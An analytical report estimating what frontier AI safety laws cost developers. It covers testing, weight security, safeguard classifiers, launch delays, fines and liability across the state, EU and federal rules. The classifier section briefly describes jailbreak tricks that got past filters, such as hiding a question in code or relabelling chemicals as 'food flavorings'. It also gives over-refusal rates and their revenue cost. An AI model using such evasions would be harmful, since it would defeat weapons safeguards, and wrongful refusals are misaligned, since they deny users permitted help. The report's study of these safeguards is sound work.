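Testing periods were clearly shorter in 2025 than for the earliest models, but they have not fallen steadily since. EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry* reports more than six months of evaluation for GPT-4 and less than a week for o3, and attributes the o3 figure to the *Financial Times*' sources. METR's work on o3 took at least 15 days, so the shorter figure can't describe all of the testing. Many developers don't disclose their testing periods, so the published ones are a selective sample.

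A shorter testing period doesn't necessarily make testing cheaper. Forty people working for one week cost the same as ten people working for four weeks, and 700,000 chip-hours cost about the same whether they are used over a month or a weekend. The software behind *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* cut evaluation time from weeks to hours by running tests in parallel. But some work can't be compressed, so a shorter period can mean less testing and therefore a lower cost. Apollo Research, for example, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time.

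### How much testing the law adds

None of the three state laws names any of the tests in the worked example. OpenAI ran them under its own safety framework, which California law now requires it to follow. The company began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, three years before the EU's duties took effect. The cyber and research tests also have commercial value because they measure abilities that OpenAI sells to customers or uses itself. For a company like OpenAI, most of the $2.2 million to $24.5 million belongs in v₀, the amount it would have spent per model without the law.

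The EU rules could add more cost because they require testing, and the Code of Practice describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, though Anthropic may still have met the Code, since its own staff may have tested the model for much longer. If ten outside experts worked all 17 additional days at the rate calculated from UK AISI's budget, it would cost about $580,000 for each organisation. Whether the developer would pay for this depends on who employs the testers. The estimate excludes any revenue the developer might lose by waiting.

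For a developer that has never done such testing, nearly the whole budget would be additional spending. It could save some money by using public benchmarks and existing human baselines, but it would have to hire and train its first evaluators, who are scarce. METR's post on the laboratory trial describes talent as a bigger obstacle than money, and Barnes says that rapidly rising pay at AI companies makes it harder for METR to recruit. If new laws lead many developers to hire evaluators at once, salaries could rise above the $220 an hour assumed here.

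## What security and safeguards cost: engineering estimates

Developers have to protect a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, from theft, and run safeguards to stop customers from using the model to do harm, such as building a weapon. Tests can reveal that a model would give such help, but they can't prevent it. The estimates so far leave out most of this protective work, which may be the most expensive part of compliance because strict security can slow down every chip a company uses and safeguards have to check every request.

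### Five levels of security

A thief who copies the weights can run the model without its safeguards and without paying to train it. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for the research institute RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels according to the attackers a developer could probably stop:

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
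| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hackers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers |

SL5 is meant to stop far stronger attackers than SL3. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares an SL5 attack to the work of 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. A final training run of 10^26 FLOP costs $180 million, so attackers with the full budget could spend more than five times that amount on stealing the model.

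### What the laws require

The three state laws set no minimum security level, so a large developer only has to meet the level it promises in its safety framework, whether that is SL2 or the much more expensive SL4.

The AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Under the Code of Practice, developers must set a security goal that specifies which attackers they intend to stop (text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, 2025). The final Code doesn't specify a RAND security level (SL), but the goal must cover insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state, which is roughly SL3. A sample safety framework by METR makes this connection explicit and requires at least SL3.

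This standard may become stricter. The Code commits developers to a "state-of-the-art" framework, which it defines as one that goes beyond best practice (METR 2025, in a later version of its sample). If the leading companies moved to SL4, a regulator could reasonably ask whether SL3 was still adequate.

None of these laws requires SL5, so its cost is not a compliance cost today, but it gives an idea of what a much stricter law could cost.

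### The cost of stronger security

Staff probably account for much of the expense at SL3. If a developer needed 100 more security specialists to reach that level, which is a guess, they would cost $46 million a year at the $220 an hour used for the other budgets. That is 0.1 per cent of You's estimate of Anthropic's compute spending, roughly $40 billion a year, but about 30 times the cost of the paperwork.

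Nevo gives the best-known figure for the cost of SL5 in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*: "tens of billions" of dollars for full-scale data centres. For comparison, OpenAI spent $34 billion in total in 2025, according to audited documents seen by Zitron (2026, *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*).

Nevo's figure is a gross cost, and most of it may have little to do with security, since an ordinary data centre of that size also costs tens of billions. Tully puts chips and other equipment at around 80 per cent of a data centre's cost, which would be about $24 billion of a $30 billion site, leaving $6 billion for everything else. If secure construction doubled that $6 billion, it would add a fifth to the original price. Spread over 15 years, the extra $6 billion is $400 million a year, or about 1 per cent of Anthropic's current compute spending. Special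 chips and shielded equipment would add to this.

Developers might not have to pay the full cost. Nevo proposes that the US government own the facilities and run them with private partners, after testing the designs in small prototypes that can serve models but not train them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that SL5 is far beyond what private firms can provide, partly because only a government can offer counterintelligence support. It suggests co-funding, guaranteed government purchases or shared infrastructure.

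The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues shows where the other costs would come from. The developer would keep its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection, in windowless rooms that block radio signals. The computers that hold the weights would sit in shielded racks. At least two people with the highest internal clearance would have to be present in these rooms at all times and escort anyone without that clearance. Keeping two people on duty around the clock takes 17,520 hours of work a year, which costs $3.9 million per site at $220 an hour.

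Slower research could cost much more than guards. Under the draft, researchers would have to test and cryptographically sign every program before running it on the machines that hold the weights, so they could not write and run code interactively there. They could still try out new code quickly elsewhere on the isolated network.

If these rules took two hours of a 40-hour week from each of 1,000 researchers, the lost time would be worth about $23 million a year. If the same delays left research chips idle for 5 per cent of the time, a company spending $20 billion a year on research computing would waste $1 billion of it. A slowdown therefore costs far more in computing than in salaries, unless the company can use the chips for other work while researchers wait.

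Encryption between chips could have a similar effect by lowering utilisation. For illustration, if utilisation fell from 40 to 38 per cent, a run would need about 5 per cent more chip-hours, and its cost would rise from $180 million to $189 million. Thiergart and colleagues found gaps in the security features of current chips, so the actual loss depends partly on chips that manufacturers have yet to design. They warn that such features take years to develop, so a company can't simply buy them when a law takes effect.

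The restriction on moving data could be even more expensive. Each set of machines that holds the weights would have to stay in one building, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave it. Larger transfers would have to be made on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues say this might prevent developers from training one model across several sites. A company with chips in five places might have to build one very large site or train smaller models, and neither cost would appear in a security budget.

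The group behind the draft wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Nevo also recommends preparing the tools without necessarily using them, and argues that preparation alone doesn't slow AI development. The cost of preparing would then be mostly construction and engineering. The billion-dollar losses in the examples would begin only when the company switched the restrictions on.

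### Safeguards that run on every request

A classifier is a smaller AI model that reads users' requests and the main model's answers, and blocks dangerous exchanges. Anthropic has published unusually good measurements of what its classifiers cost, which screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate classifiers for questions and answers. It added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to serve the model and refused an extra 0.38 per cent of a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, or about 19. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this version cut the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86 to 4.4 per cent.

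Attackers got around the separate classifiers for questions and answers by scattering a dangerous question through computer code, or by telling the model to call chemicals "food flavorings" in its answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a single classifier that reads each answer together with the question. This classifier roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses, but it needed 50 per cent more computing than the separate classifiers.

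They then cut the cost in two steps. First, a small classifier checked all traffic and passed about 10 per cent of it to a larger one. The small classifier accounted for 77 per cent of the remaining cost because it processed everything. Second, they replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the main model already calculates as it writes. In their example, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe passed about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the larger classifier.

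| System | Computing cost, earlier system = 100 | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The 3.5 per cent is a share of the old classifiers' cost, not of the cost of serving the model. If the old system added 23.7 per cent to the serving cost, the new one adds about 0.8 per cent. This is consistent with Anthropic's figure of roughly 1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.

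Anthropic reports that refusals fell by 87 per cent, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent, but the two figures come from different samples and different main models. In the later comparison, the refusal rate with separate classifiers was 0.073 per cent, so the 0.05 per cent figure is only about a third lower. The final system also refused slightly more requests than the version before it.

Wrongful refusals cost the developer revenue rather than computing. Tully puts Anthropic's revenue at $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $46 billion a year. If revenue fell in proportion to refusals, a wrongful refusal rate of 0.38 per cent would cost $176 million a year, and a rate of 0.05 per cent would cost $23 million. One refused question rarely makes a customer leave, but a biology company whose work repeatedly triggers the filter might well cancel its subscription.

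Testers spent about 1,736 hours attacking the final classifier system and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. At the $148 an hour that cybersecurity consultants charge, their time would cost $257,000, a small development expense compared with the cost of running the system.

### One per cent in dollars

Anthropic's research probably takes 40 to 60 per cent of its compute spending, which leaves $16 billion to $24 billion a year for serving users. At the midpoint of $20 billion, classifiers that add 1 per cent to the cost of serving users would cost $200 million a year.

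At 1 per cent of a $20 billion serving bill, the classifiers would cost $200 million. The highest estimates so far for administration and testing total $131 million, made up of $1.6 million for paperwork, $6.4 million for an audit and $123 million for testing five releases. The classifiers would still exceed that total at a serving bill of $16 billion, where they would cost $160 million. The first version of the classifiers, at 23.7 per cent, would have cost $4.7 billion on the $20 billion bill.

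The formula for the cost ratio therefore needs another term:

r = (F + vN + sQ) / D

Q is the yearly cost of serving users without safeguards, and s is the fraction by which safeguards raise that cost. Paperwork becomes a smaller percentage of spending as a company grows, but safeguards don't, because their cost rises with use. If Q makes up half of D and s is 1 per cent, safeguards add about 0.5 percentage points to the ratio whether the company spends $1 billion or $100 billion.

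The $200 million could be too high or too low. A developer may decide that its weaker models don't need the classifiers, which would reduce the bill. But Anthropic's 1 per cent is for a large, expensive model, and the same classifier would add a higher percentage to the cost of serving a small one. Filters for cyberattacks would also add to the cost, and might refuse more legitimate requests, since security professionals ask many of the same questions as criminals.

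When chips are scarce, the company also gives up more than the computing bill shows. By Tully's figures, Anthropic earned about $2.07 in revenue for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, $200 million of computing could have supported about $414 million in sales. This comparison is rough because Anthropic also uses much of its compute for research, which brings in no revenue until later.

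### How much developers would spend anyway

Developers have commercial reasons to protect their weights, since a rival who stole them would get the product without paying for the research. They also have to protect their methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that knowledge of these methods can bring a large commercial advantage, and that an employee can reveal some of it in a short conversation. Background checks and access controls help protect both weights and methods.

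Security is a joint cost, because the same guard protects the company's profits and the public. The incremental cost of a legal requirement doesn't depend on how an accountant splits the guard's salary between those two purposes. If a company would spend $60 million on security for commercial reasons and the law requires $100 million, the law adds $40 million.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* rates frontier companies' security as broadly equivalent to SL3 already. If so, the Code requires little more than maintaining that level. But Campos doubted that companies would meet the Code's requirement by mid-2026, and outsiders can't easily check who is right. When Nevo wrote, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for some models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. A company's actual security may be better than its public commitment, but the plan suggests that commercial motives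 alone don't always lead to SL3.

Nevo gives two reasons why they might not. First, a company bears only part of the harm from a theft. If a foreign state planted a hidden flaw in a model for use in wartime, for instance, the company's peacetime profits would be unaffected. Second, heavy spending on security puts a company at a disadvantage if its competitors don't do the same. A RAND review of security rules in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care found that the bodies behind them believed market forces alone were not enough. A rule that applies to every competitor removes much of the disadvantage, so spending the same $40 million may do a company less commercial harm when the law requires it of everyone.

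The incremental cost depends heavily on the security level. At SL3, security that companies would buy anyway for commercial reasons probably accounts for much of the cost. It accounts for much less at SL5, because few companies would isolate their whole research network to keep out a competitor.

Much of the spending on safeguards also came before the laws. Anthropic published its first classifiers in January 2025, seven months before the EU duties began, and Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI uses a similar two-stage filter for biology. The Code now commits developers to safeguards that keep systemic risks acceptable throughout a model's life. This duty adds almost no cost at first for a company that already runs classifiers. But if a company with a $20 billion serving bill ever wanted to switch its classifiers off to save $200 million a year, the law's incremental cost would rise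 to that amount.

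## Delay, penalties and liability: costs outside the compliance budget

At the highest estimates so far, a large developer would spend about $377 million a year on compliance: $8 million on paperwork and an audit, $123 million on testing, $46 million on extra security staff and $200 million on classifiers. That is just under 1 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending. But opponents of safety laws often worry more about a late launch, a fine or a lawsuit after an accident. Compliance budgets include none of these, and a late launch can cost more than the entire compliance budget.

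### What a late launch costs

A company that launches a model late loses the extra profit the model would have earned in the meantime. It may also lose customers to a rival that launched first. A simple formula covers both:

cost of delay = w × R × g × m + L

Here w is the number of weeks lost, R is the company's weekly revenue, g is the fraction by which the new model would raise that revenue, and m is the margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving users. L is the profit lost to rivals.

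Anthropic's compute bill of $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 was 58 per cent of its revenue, so revenue was about $17 billion, or $1.3 billion a week. If a new model would raise revenue by 10 per cent at a margin of 60 per cent, each week of delay costs $78 million. Both percentages are guesses, although the margin lies between the 40 per cent reported for 2025 and the 65 to 76 per cent implied by the estimates of Anthropic's current serving costs. If customers who bring in 1 per cent of revenue also leave for half a year, L is another $203 million at the same margin.

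| Delay | New model adds 2% to revenue | Adds 10% | Adds 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | $16 million | $78 million | $234 million |
| 3 weeks | $47 million | $234 million | $702 million |
| 8 weeks | $125 million | $624 million | $1.9 billion |

The table leaves out L. In the middle column, a delay of just over two days costs $24.5 million, as much as the most expensive testing budget for one release. A delay of about five weeks costs as much as the full $377 million of yearly compliance costs, or just over two weeks if the company also loses $203 million to rivals. For a minor update that adds 2 per cent to revenue, the delay would have to last 24 weeks to cost $377 million.

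Only time that the law adds should count as a cost of delay. If a company tests for the Code of Practice's 20 business days but would have spent three of those four weeks preparing the launch anyway, it loses one week. The loss is also smaller when chips are scarce, because a company that is already using all of its chips to serve an older model can't sell much more until it gets new ones. Launching the better model earlier would only let it charge more.

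If five releases in a year each added 10 per cent to revenue and each launched three weeks late, the delays would cost $1.2 billion in total, or about 3 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending.

### Delays that apply to everyone

L is large only if a rival doesn't have to wait. In the example, a company loses $437 million if it alone tests for three extra weeks. If its competitors have to do the same, the loss falls to $234 million because customers have no newer model to switch to.

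Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act, used this reasoning to argue for common rules in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*. He describes a company that tests for six months while its competitor tests for three and launches first. The careful company loses market share, so it cuts its next round of testing to three months, then to two, then to one. On this view, a law can reduce the market share a company loses by testing carefully.

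The argument works best for a law that sets a minimum amount of testing. The state laws set no minimum, so a developer under pressure can promise less testing in its framework. The voluntary Code comes closer to a common minimum, but a company can launch elsewhere first and lose only those weeks of European sales.

Bores also denies that such rules drive companies away, and points out that Wall Street stayed in New York after the state imposed cybersecurity rules on financial institutions in 2017. Banks have many other reasons to be in New York, so this is weak evidence about AI companies. The bill's scope is a better argument. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* notes that the version the legislature passed covered models developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state. A company that moved its offices would still have had to comply unless it also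 gave up its New York customers.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic has already had to take a model off the market, though no safety statute required it. On 12 June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that, in practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from everyone. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the company restored access on 1 July, after 19 days.

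Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter was $11.6 billion, or about $890 million a week. If losing Fable 5 cut revenue by 10 per cent, the suspension cost about $145 million, again assuming a 60 per cent margin and not counting customers who left for good. The actual cost depends on how many users went back to an older Claude model.

Bullock calls the order a de facto licensing regime and objects that the company had no due process. Bove (2026) calls the settlement a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The episode affects estimates of the incremental cost of new laws, because a developer runs some risk that the government will stop its model even without a federal statute. A law with clear grounds, deadlines and appeals could make such a stoppage shorter or less likely.

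### Maximum fines

The final version of California's SB 1047 would have fined developers 10 per cent of a model's training compute cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, according to *Guide to SB 1047*, a detailed reading by Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill. The last amendments limited these fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk of it.

The final RAISE Act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the version that passed in June 2025. The figures of 5 and 15 per cent of compute cost that also circulate don't match the June text. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

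The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's revenue for 2026 will be about $50 billion if the fourth quarter matches the third, so its maximum fine in 2027 would be about $1.5 billion. Its maximum in 2026 would be $135 million, based on the $4.5 billion of revenue it expected for 2025.

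Some federal bills would impose daily fines. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Lori Trahan, set fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, and up to $10 million a day for breaking an emergency order (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). A 2025 Senate bill would fine companies at least $1 million for each day they deployed an advanced model without taking part in a federal testing programme (Legisletter, *S. 2938*).

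| Law or bill | Example | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Run that cost $180 million | Up to $18 million, then $54 million |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Any | Up to $10 million, then $30 million |
| RAISE Act, final | Any | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 53 | Any | Up to $1 million |
| EU AI Act | Turnover of $50 billion | Up to $1.5 billion |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | 30 days in breach of an emergency order | Up to $300 million |
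| S. 2938 | 30 days of unapproved deployment | At least $30 million |

### Expected fines

The expected cost of a fine is its size multiplied by the probability of paying it. A 10 per cent chance of a single $1 million fine in California has an expected cost of $100,000. A 1 per cent chance of the maximum EU fine of $1.5 billion has an expected cost of $15 million. These probabilities are invented, but they would have to be far off for California's fines to have the higher expected cost.

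These amounts should not be added to the full cost of compliance, because a company that complies is unlikely to be fined. The better comparison is between the cost of complying and the risk of a fine. In California, the paperwork costs at least $1.1 million in the first year, more than the maximum fine for one violation. A company that cared only about money and expected at most one fine would save money by ignoring the law. Companies also care about their reputation and could face several fines, but a fine too small to make a company do the paperwork can't be a serious reason to cancel a model that costs $180 million to train.

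The EU fine is large enough to change behaviour. Testing costs $123 million a year at the high estimate, so a company facing a maximum fine of $1.5 billion would save money by complying if skipping the tests carried more than an 8 per cent chance of that fine.

The model in the example earns $78 million a week, or about $11 million a day, which is slightly more than the FRONTIER Act's highest daily fine. A company might therefore prefer to pay the fine and keep the model available, which may be why the bill also made wilful violations of an emergency order a crime.

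### Liability after an accident

Liability for damages has no such ceiling. SB 1047 concerned mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and a developer that had failed to take reasonable care could have owed compensation on top of the fine. Its expected liability is:

a × c × H

where a is the probability of a catastrophe involving the model, c is the probability that a court then finds the developer careless and responsible, and H is the damages. With a at 1 per cent a year, c at 20 per cent and H at $10 billion, expected liability is $20 million a year. The expected SB 1047 fine, at the same probabilities and $18 million, is just $36,000.

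A developer can't look up c, because a court applies the "reasonable care" standard after the event. If a law listed ten tests and protected every company that passed them, c would fall to zero after the tenth test and the developer could stop testing. Under a vague standard, another test might always help in court. If $5 million of further testing cut c from 20 to 10 per cent, it would save $10 million in expected liability. The developer might also delay the model's release further or cancel it, even though the company has broken no rule and will probably never pay a fine.

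Some of that caution is useful, such as an extra test that prevents an accident, but a report that only makes the company look better in court is mostly waste. The deterrent effect is also stronger for models whose weights anyone can download. SB 1047 would have left the original developer responsible for modified versions unless someone else spent at least $10 million on the changes, and the developer can't monitor or withdraw copies on other people's computers.

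Supporters reply that ordinary negligence law already applies. Mowshowitz argues that a developer whose carelessness leads to a catastrophe would be sued under current law and would probably lose, and might have to pay punitive damages. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes a much stricter system, notes that AI firms already have some negligence liability. If so, most of the $20 million in the example is not a cost of SB 1047.

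The reply is largely right, but the bill would still have had some effect. SB 1047 would have given the Attorney General clear standing to sue, and courts would have considered the quality of the developer's safety plan and whether the company followed it. If that raised c from 20 to 25 per cent, expected liability would rise by $5 million a year. For a company with a good plan, the same evidence could lower c. The amendments also limited liability by replacing "reasonable assurance" with the familiar standard of reasonable care and excluding harm from information that was already public.

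The RAISE Act as first passed contained a similar uncertainty. It banned the deployment of any model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Gluck classifies this ban as strict liability, but that term normally means liability regardless of how careful someone was, and liability under this ban depends on what counts as reasonable. Gluck also found that the bill's less detailed rules for safety protocols left companies less certain how to comply. SB 53 has no such ban. Its requirements are closer to a checklist, which helps explain why it is less of a deterrent.

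### Approval before release

A disclosure law need hardly delay a launch, because the developer can publish the required documents the same day. Bullock says that xAI, the company behind Grok, complies with SB 53 through a "barebones" framework, and that California has no realistic way to demand more. This weakens the law as a safety measure but keeps the cost of compliance low.

Three bills before Congress in December 2026 would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so developers would have to meet the federal duties as well as any stricter state ones.

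| | Who tests or checks the model | When a launch could be delayed |
|---|---|---|
| State disclosure laws | The developer; in Illinois, an auditor checks its procedures | Rarely, since no approval is needed |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | If the government blocks a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Before every release of an advanced model, until it is approved |
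| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Before release, and before the company uses the model itself |

The cost of the FRONTIER Act would depend mostly on how often the government used its emergency powers. Under the July version, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless renewed. A 45-day suspension would cost the company in the example about $500 million, or $700 million including losses to rivals, which the order would not bind. If the chance of such a suspension were 1 per cent a year, the expected annual cost would be $7 million. The July version also made these orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, which could have ruled out some improvised interventions.

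Under the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, every covered release would need approval, so the chance of a wait would be close to 100 per cent and the cost would depend mainly on its length. American drug law offers a rough guide to that length. According to *Certified Safe*, the Food and Drug Administration originally had 60 days to reject a new drug, and Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962. At $78 million a week, 60 days would cost a frontier developer about $670 million per model and 180 days about $2 billion. A rival may overtake a frontier model within months, whereas a drug can sell for decades after approval.

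*Certified Safe* would also require permission before training, and lists keeping regulatory overhead low among its five main challenges. A wait before training could cost less than a late launch. If a three-month run costs $180 million, leaving its chips idle costs about $14 million a week, and the company can avoid most of that by applying early or using the chips elsewhere. The company bears the full cost of a late launch only if the wait also delays the release.

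Approval times would depend heavily on the regulator's staffing. If five developers each release five models a year and each review takes one team four weeks, the reviews need 100 team-weeks. Two teams could just manage this if launches were evenly spaced. One team could finish only 13 reviews a year, leaving 12 models in the queue. At the UK AI Security Institute's rate, another team of ten would cost about $8.6 million a year, less than one developer loses in a day of delay. Companies facing a licensing law would therefore have good reason to want a well-funded regulator, even if they had to pay for it.

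A deadline for government testing can also limit delay. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) assesses a proposal that would let a developer release its model if the federal testing agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), missed its deadline. This would protect developers from a backlog, but the institute points out that the testing requirement would then be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. It also suggests that, with about five frontier laboratories, government testers might be faster than a new industry of private assessors.

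The SAFE AI Act would put those testers inside the companies, where they could start work while the developer was still training and adjusting the model. That might leave only a short wait at the end. But the bill also covers internal use, and developers use their newest models for research. If a new model made $20 billion a year of research computing 5 per cent more productive, each week researchers had to wait for it would cost about $19 million, even if the public launch was not delayed.

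The bill's liability rule could cost developers more than the wait. Hashim and colleagues say it would make them liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. If the rule applied however careful the developer had been, c would rise to 100 per cent for such accidents, and expected liability in the earlier example would rise from $20 million to $100 million a year. The developer would no longer have to guess what a court considers reasonable, but it would pay for accidents it could not have prevented. A Senate draft from September used a duty of care, the more traditional approach, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

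The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities or development inputs grow. Such limits would slow development on purpose, and the ratio of compliance costs to development spending is a poor measure of that effect. If a limit cut a company's compute spending from $40 billion to $20 billion, compliance costs of $377 million would rise from 0.9 to 1.9 per cent of that spending, but the much larger effect would be the $20 billion that the company could no longer spend.

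The sponsors released an outline of their AI safety bill on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes it as a floor for state laws, with civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. If the bill passed, the emergency powers would apply almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months, giving developers time to prepare.

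## How the burden varies with the size of the developer

Most of the cost ratios so far are below 1 per cent because the denominator is the spending of Anthropic, one of the largest developers. But the EU's duties for models with systemic risk also apply to companies that spend less than a thousandth as much, and a cost that is negligible for Anthropic could be a serious expense for them.

### The same bill for three developers

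The Future Society estimates that complying costs €981,000 for a 10^25 FLOP model, or about $1.06 million at the memo's exchange rate. Suppose three developers each pay that amount.

The largest developer spends $40 billion a year on compute, about as much as Anthropic does. The mid-sized developer trains a single model with 10^26 FLOP, and the small developer trains one with 10^25 FLOP. Both rent H100 chips at $2 an hour each, so their training runs cost $139 million and $14 million. Development spending for these two includes only the final run, not staff or experiments.

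| | Largest | Mid-sized | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development spending | $40 billion | $139 million | $14 million |
| Bill of $1.06 million | 0.003% | 0.8% | 7.6% |
| Low testing budget, $2.2 million per release | 0.03% | 1.6% | 16% |

The last row uses the low estimate for testing a release like GPT-5.6, and an assumed five releases a year for the largest developer and one for each of the others.

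The Future Society's ratio for the same model is only 0.42 per cent because its denominator is €234 million, most of which is the price of buying a whole cluster. A training run of this size now needs about 3,200 H100s for three months, or roughly 1 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 1, so a small developer can probably rent the chips instead of buying a cluster.

The small developer's ratio would be lower than 7.6 per cent if it included all development spending. If the developer employs 50 people at $458,000 each a year and spends another $14 million on experiments, development costs $51 million and the ratio falls to 2.1 per cent.

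But the estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out security. Even if the data centre's owner provides the guards and locks, ten security specialists would cost $4.6 million a year, a third of the price of the small developer's run. With the low testing budget, the total is $6.8 million, or 13 per cent of the $51 million. A company could reasonably hesitate over an expense of that size.

A small developer has less existing work to build on than a large one, so the law might cause nearly all of its compliance spending. Classifiers are less of a problem, because a company with few customers pays little to run them.

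### Revenue limits in the states and none in the EU

The small developer has no frontier duties in California, New York or Illinois, because its model was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. The mid-sized developer is above that threshold, but has only the basic duties if it earns $500 million or less. According to the text of SB 53 archived by AGORA, its transparency report needs seven items: a website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. The company must also report critical safety incidents and may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the transparency report took 120 hours at $220 an hour, it would cost about $26,000, or 0.02 per cent of the cost of the training run.

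In the EU, both companies have the full set of duties for models with systemic risk, whatever they earn. EU compliance costs are therefore highest, relative to development spending, for the companies that the American laws exempt. The argument for the EU rule is that a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's sales. California's legislature partly accepted this argument when it wrote in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation.

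The revenue limit also keeps the cost of paperwork and audits low relative to revenue. At the high estimates, a company with revenue just above $500 million would pay $1.6 million for paperwork and, from 2028, $6.4 million for the Illinois audit, which together come to 1.6 per cent of its revenue.

Revenue is an imperfect measure of what a developer can afford. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no product to sell counts as small. The laws also add together the revenues of affiliates, so a start-up controlled by a large company counts as large.

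Members of Congress have proposed other thresholds. The July version of the FRONTIER Act defined a large developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months, according to PolicyRisk. A "very large" developer needed $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) applied its outside assessments only to very large developers. A company at the lower spending threshold would average $333 million a year, so the $1.06 million cost could be at most about 0.3 per cent of that. A separate House draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, used the states' $500 million revenue threshold, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

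### Which companies the laws cover today

New York and Illinois will each publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements. Until then, outsiders have to use estimates of training compute to infer which developers are covered.

In mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 models that were probably trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. They came from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the models. The other developers included Meta, Nvidia, xAI, ByteDance, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco, all of which have ample funds. Only Inflection, Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai were at all similar to the small developer in the example.

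Even Z.ai spent $183 million on research and training compute in the first half of 2025. The $1.06 million bill would be 0.6 per cent of that. The EU rules could cover a company with a $14 million training run and almost no other spending, but the list contains no clear example of one.

Epoch gave a numerical estimate above 10^26 FLOP for only two models, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and called the second estimate speculative. More developers have probably passed that threshold since. Any that also earned more than $500 million in the previous year are subject to the full state duties.

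### Open-weight developers and companies that modify models

The state laws also apply to developers that publish their models' weights. California and New York define deployment as making a model available for "use, modification, copying" or combination with other software, which covers a public download. SB 53 saves open-weight developers some money on security, because the framework it requires only has to cover protecting unreleased weights.

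The EU's relief for open-source models doesn't cover those with systemic risk. This could be hard on a small company that gives its model away, since it has the same fixed costs as a competitor and fewer sales to pay for them. But open-weight developers at this scale haven't usually been small. Epoch's list includes Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B.

Most companies that adapt someone else's model avoid the duties. The European Commission treats a modifier as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find or estimate that figure, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 FLOP, according to the law firm Freshfields. At $2 per chip-hour, that much compute costs about $4.6 million, far more than ordinary fine-tuning.

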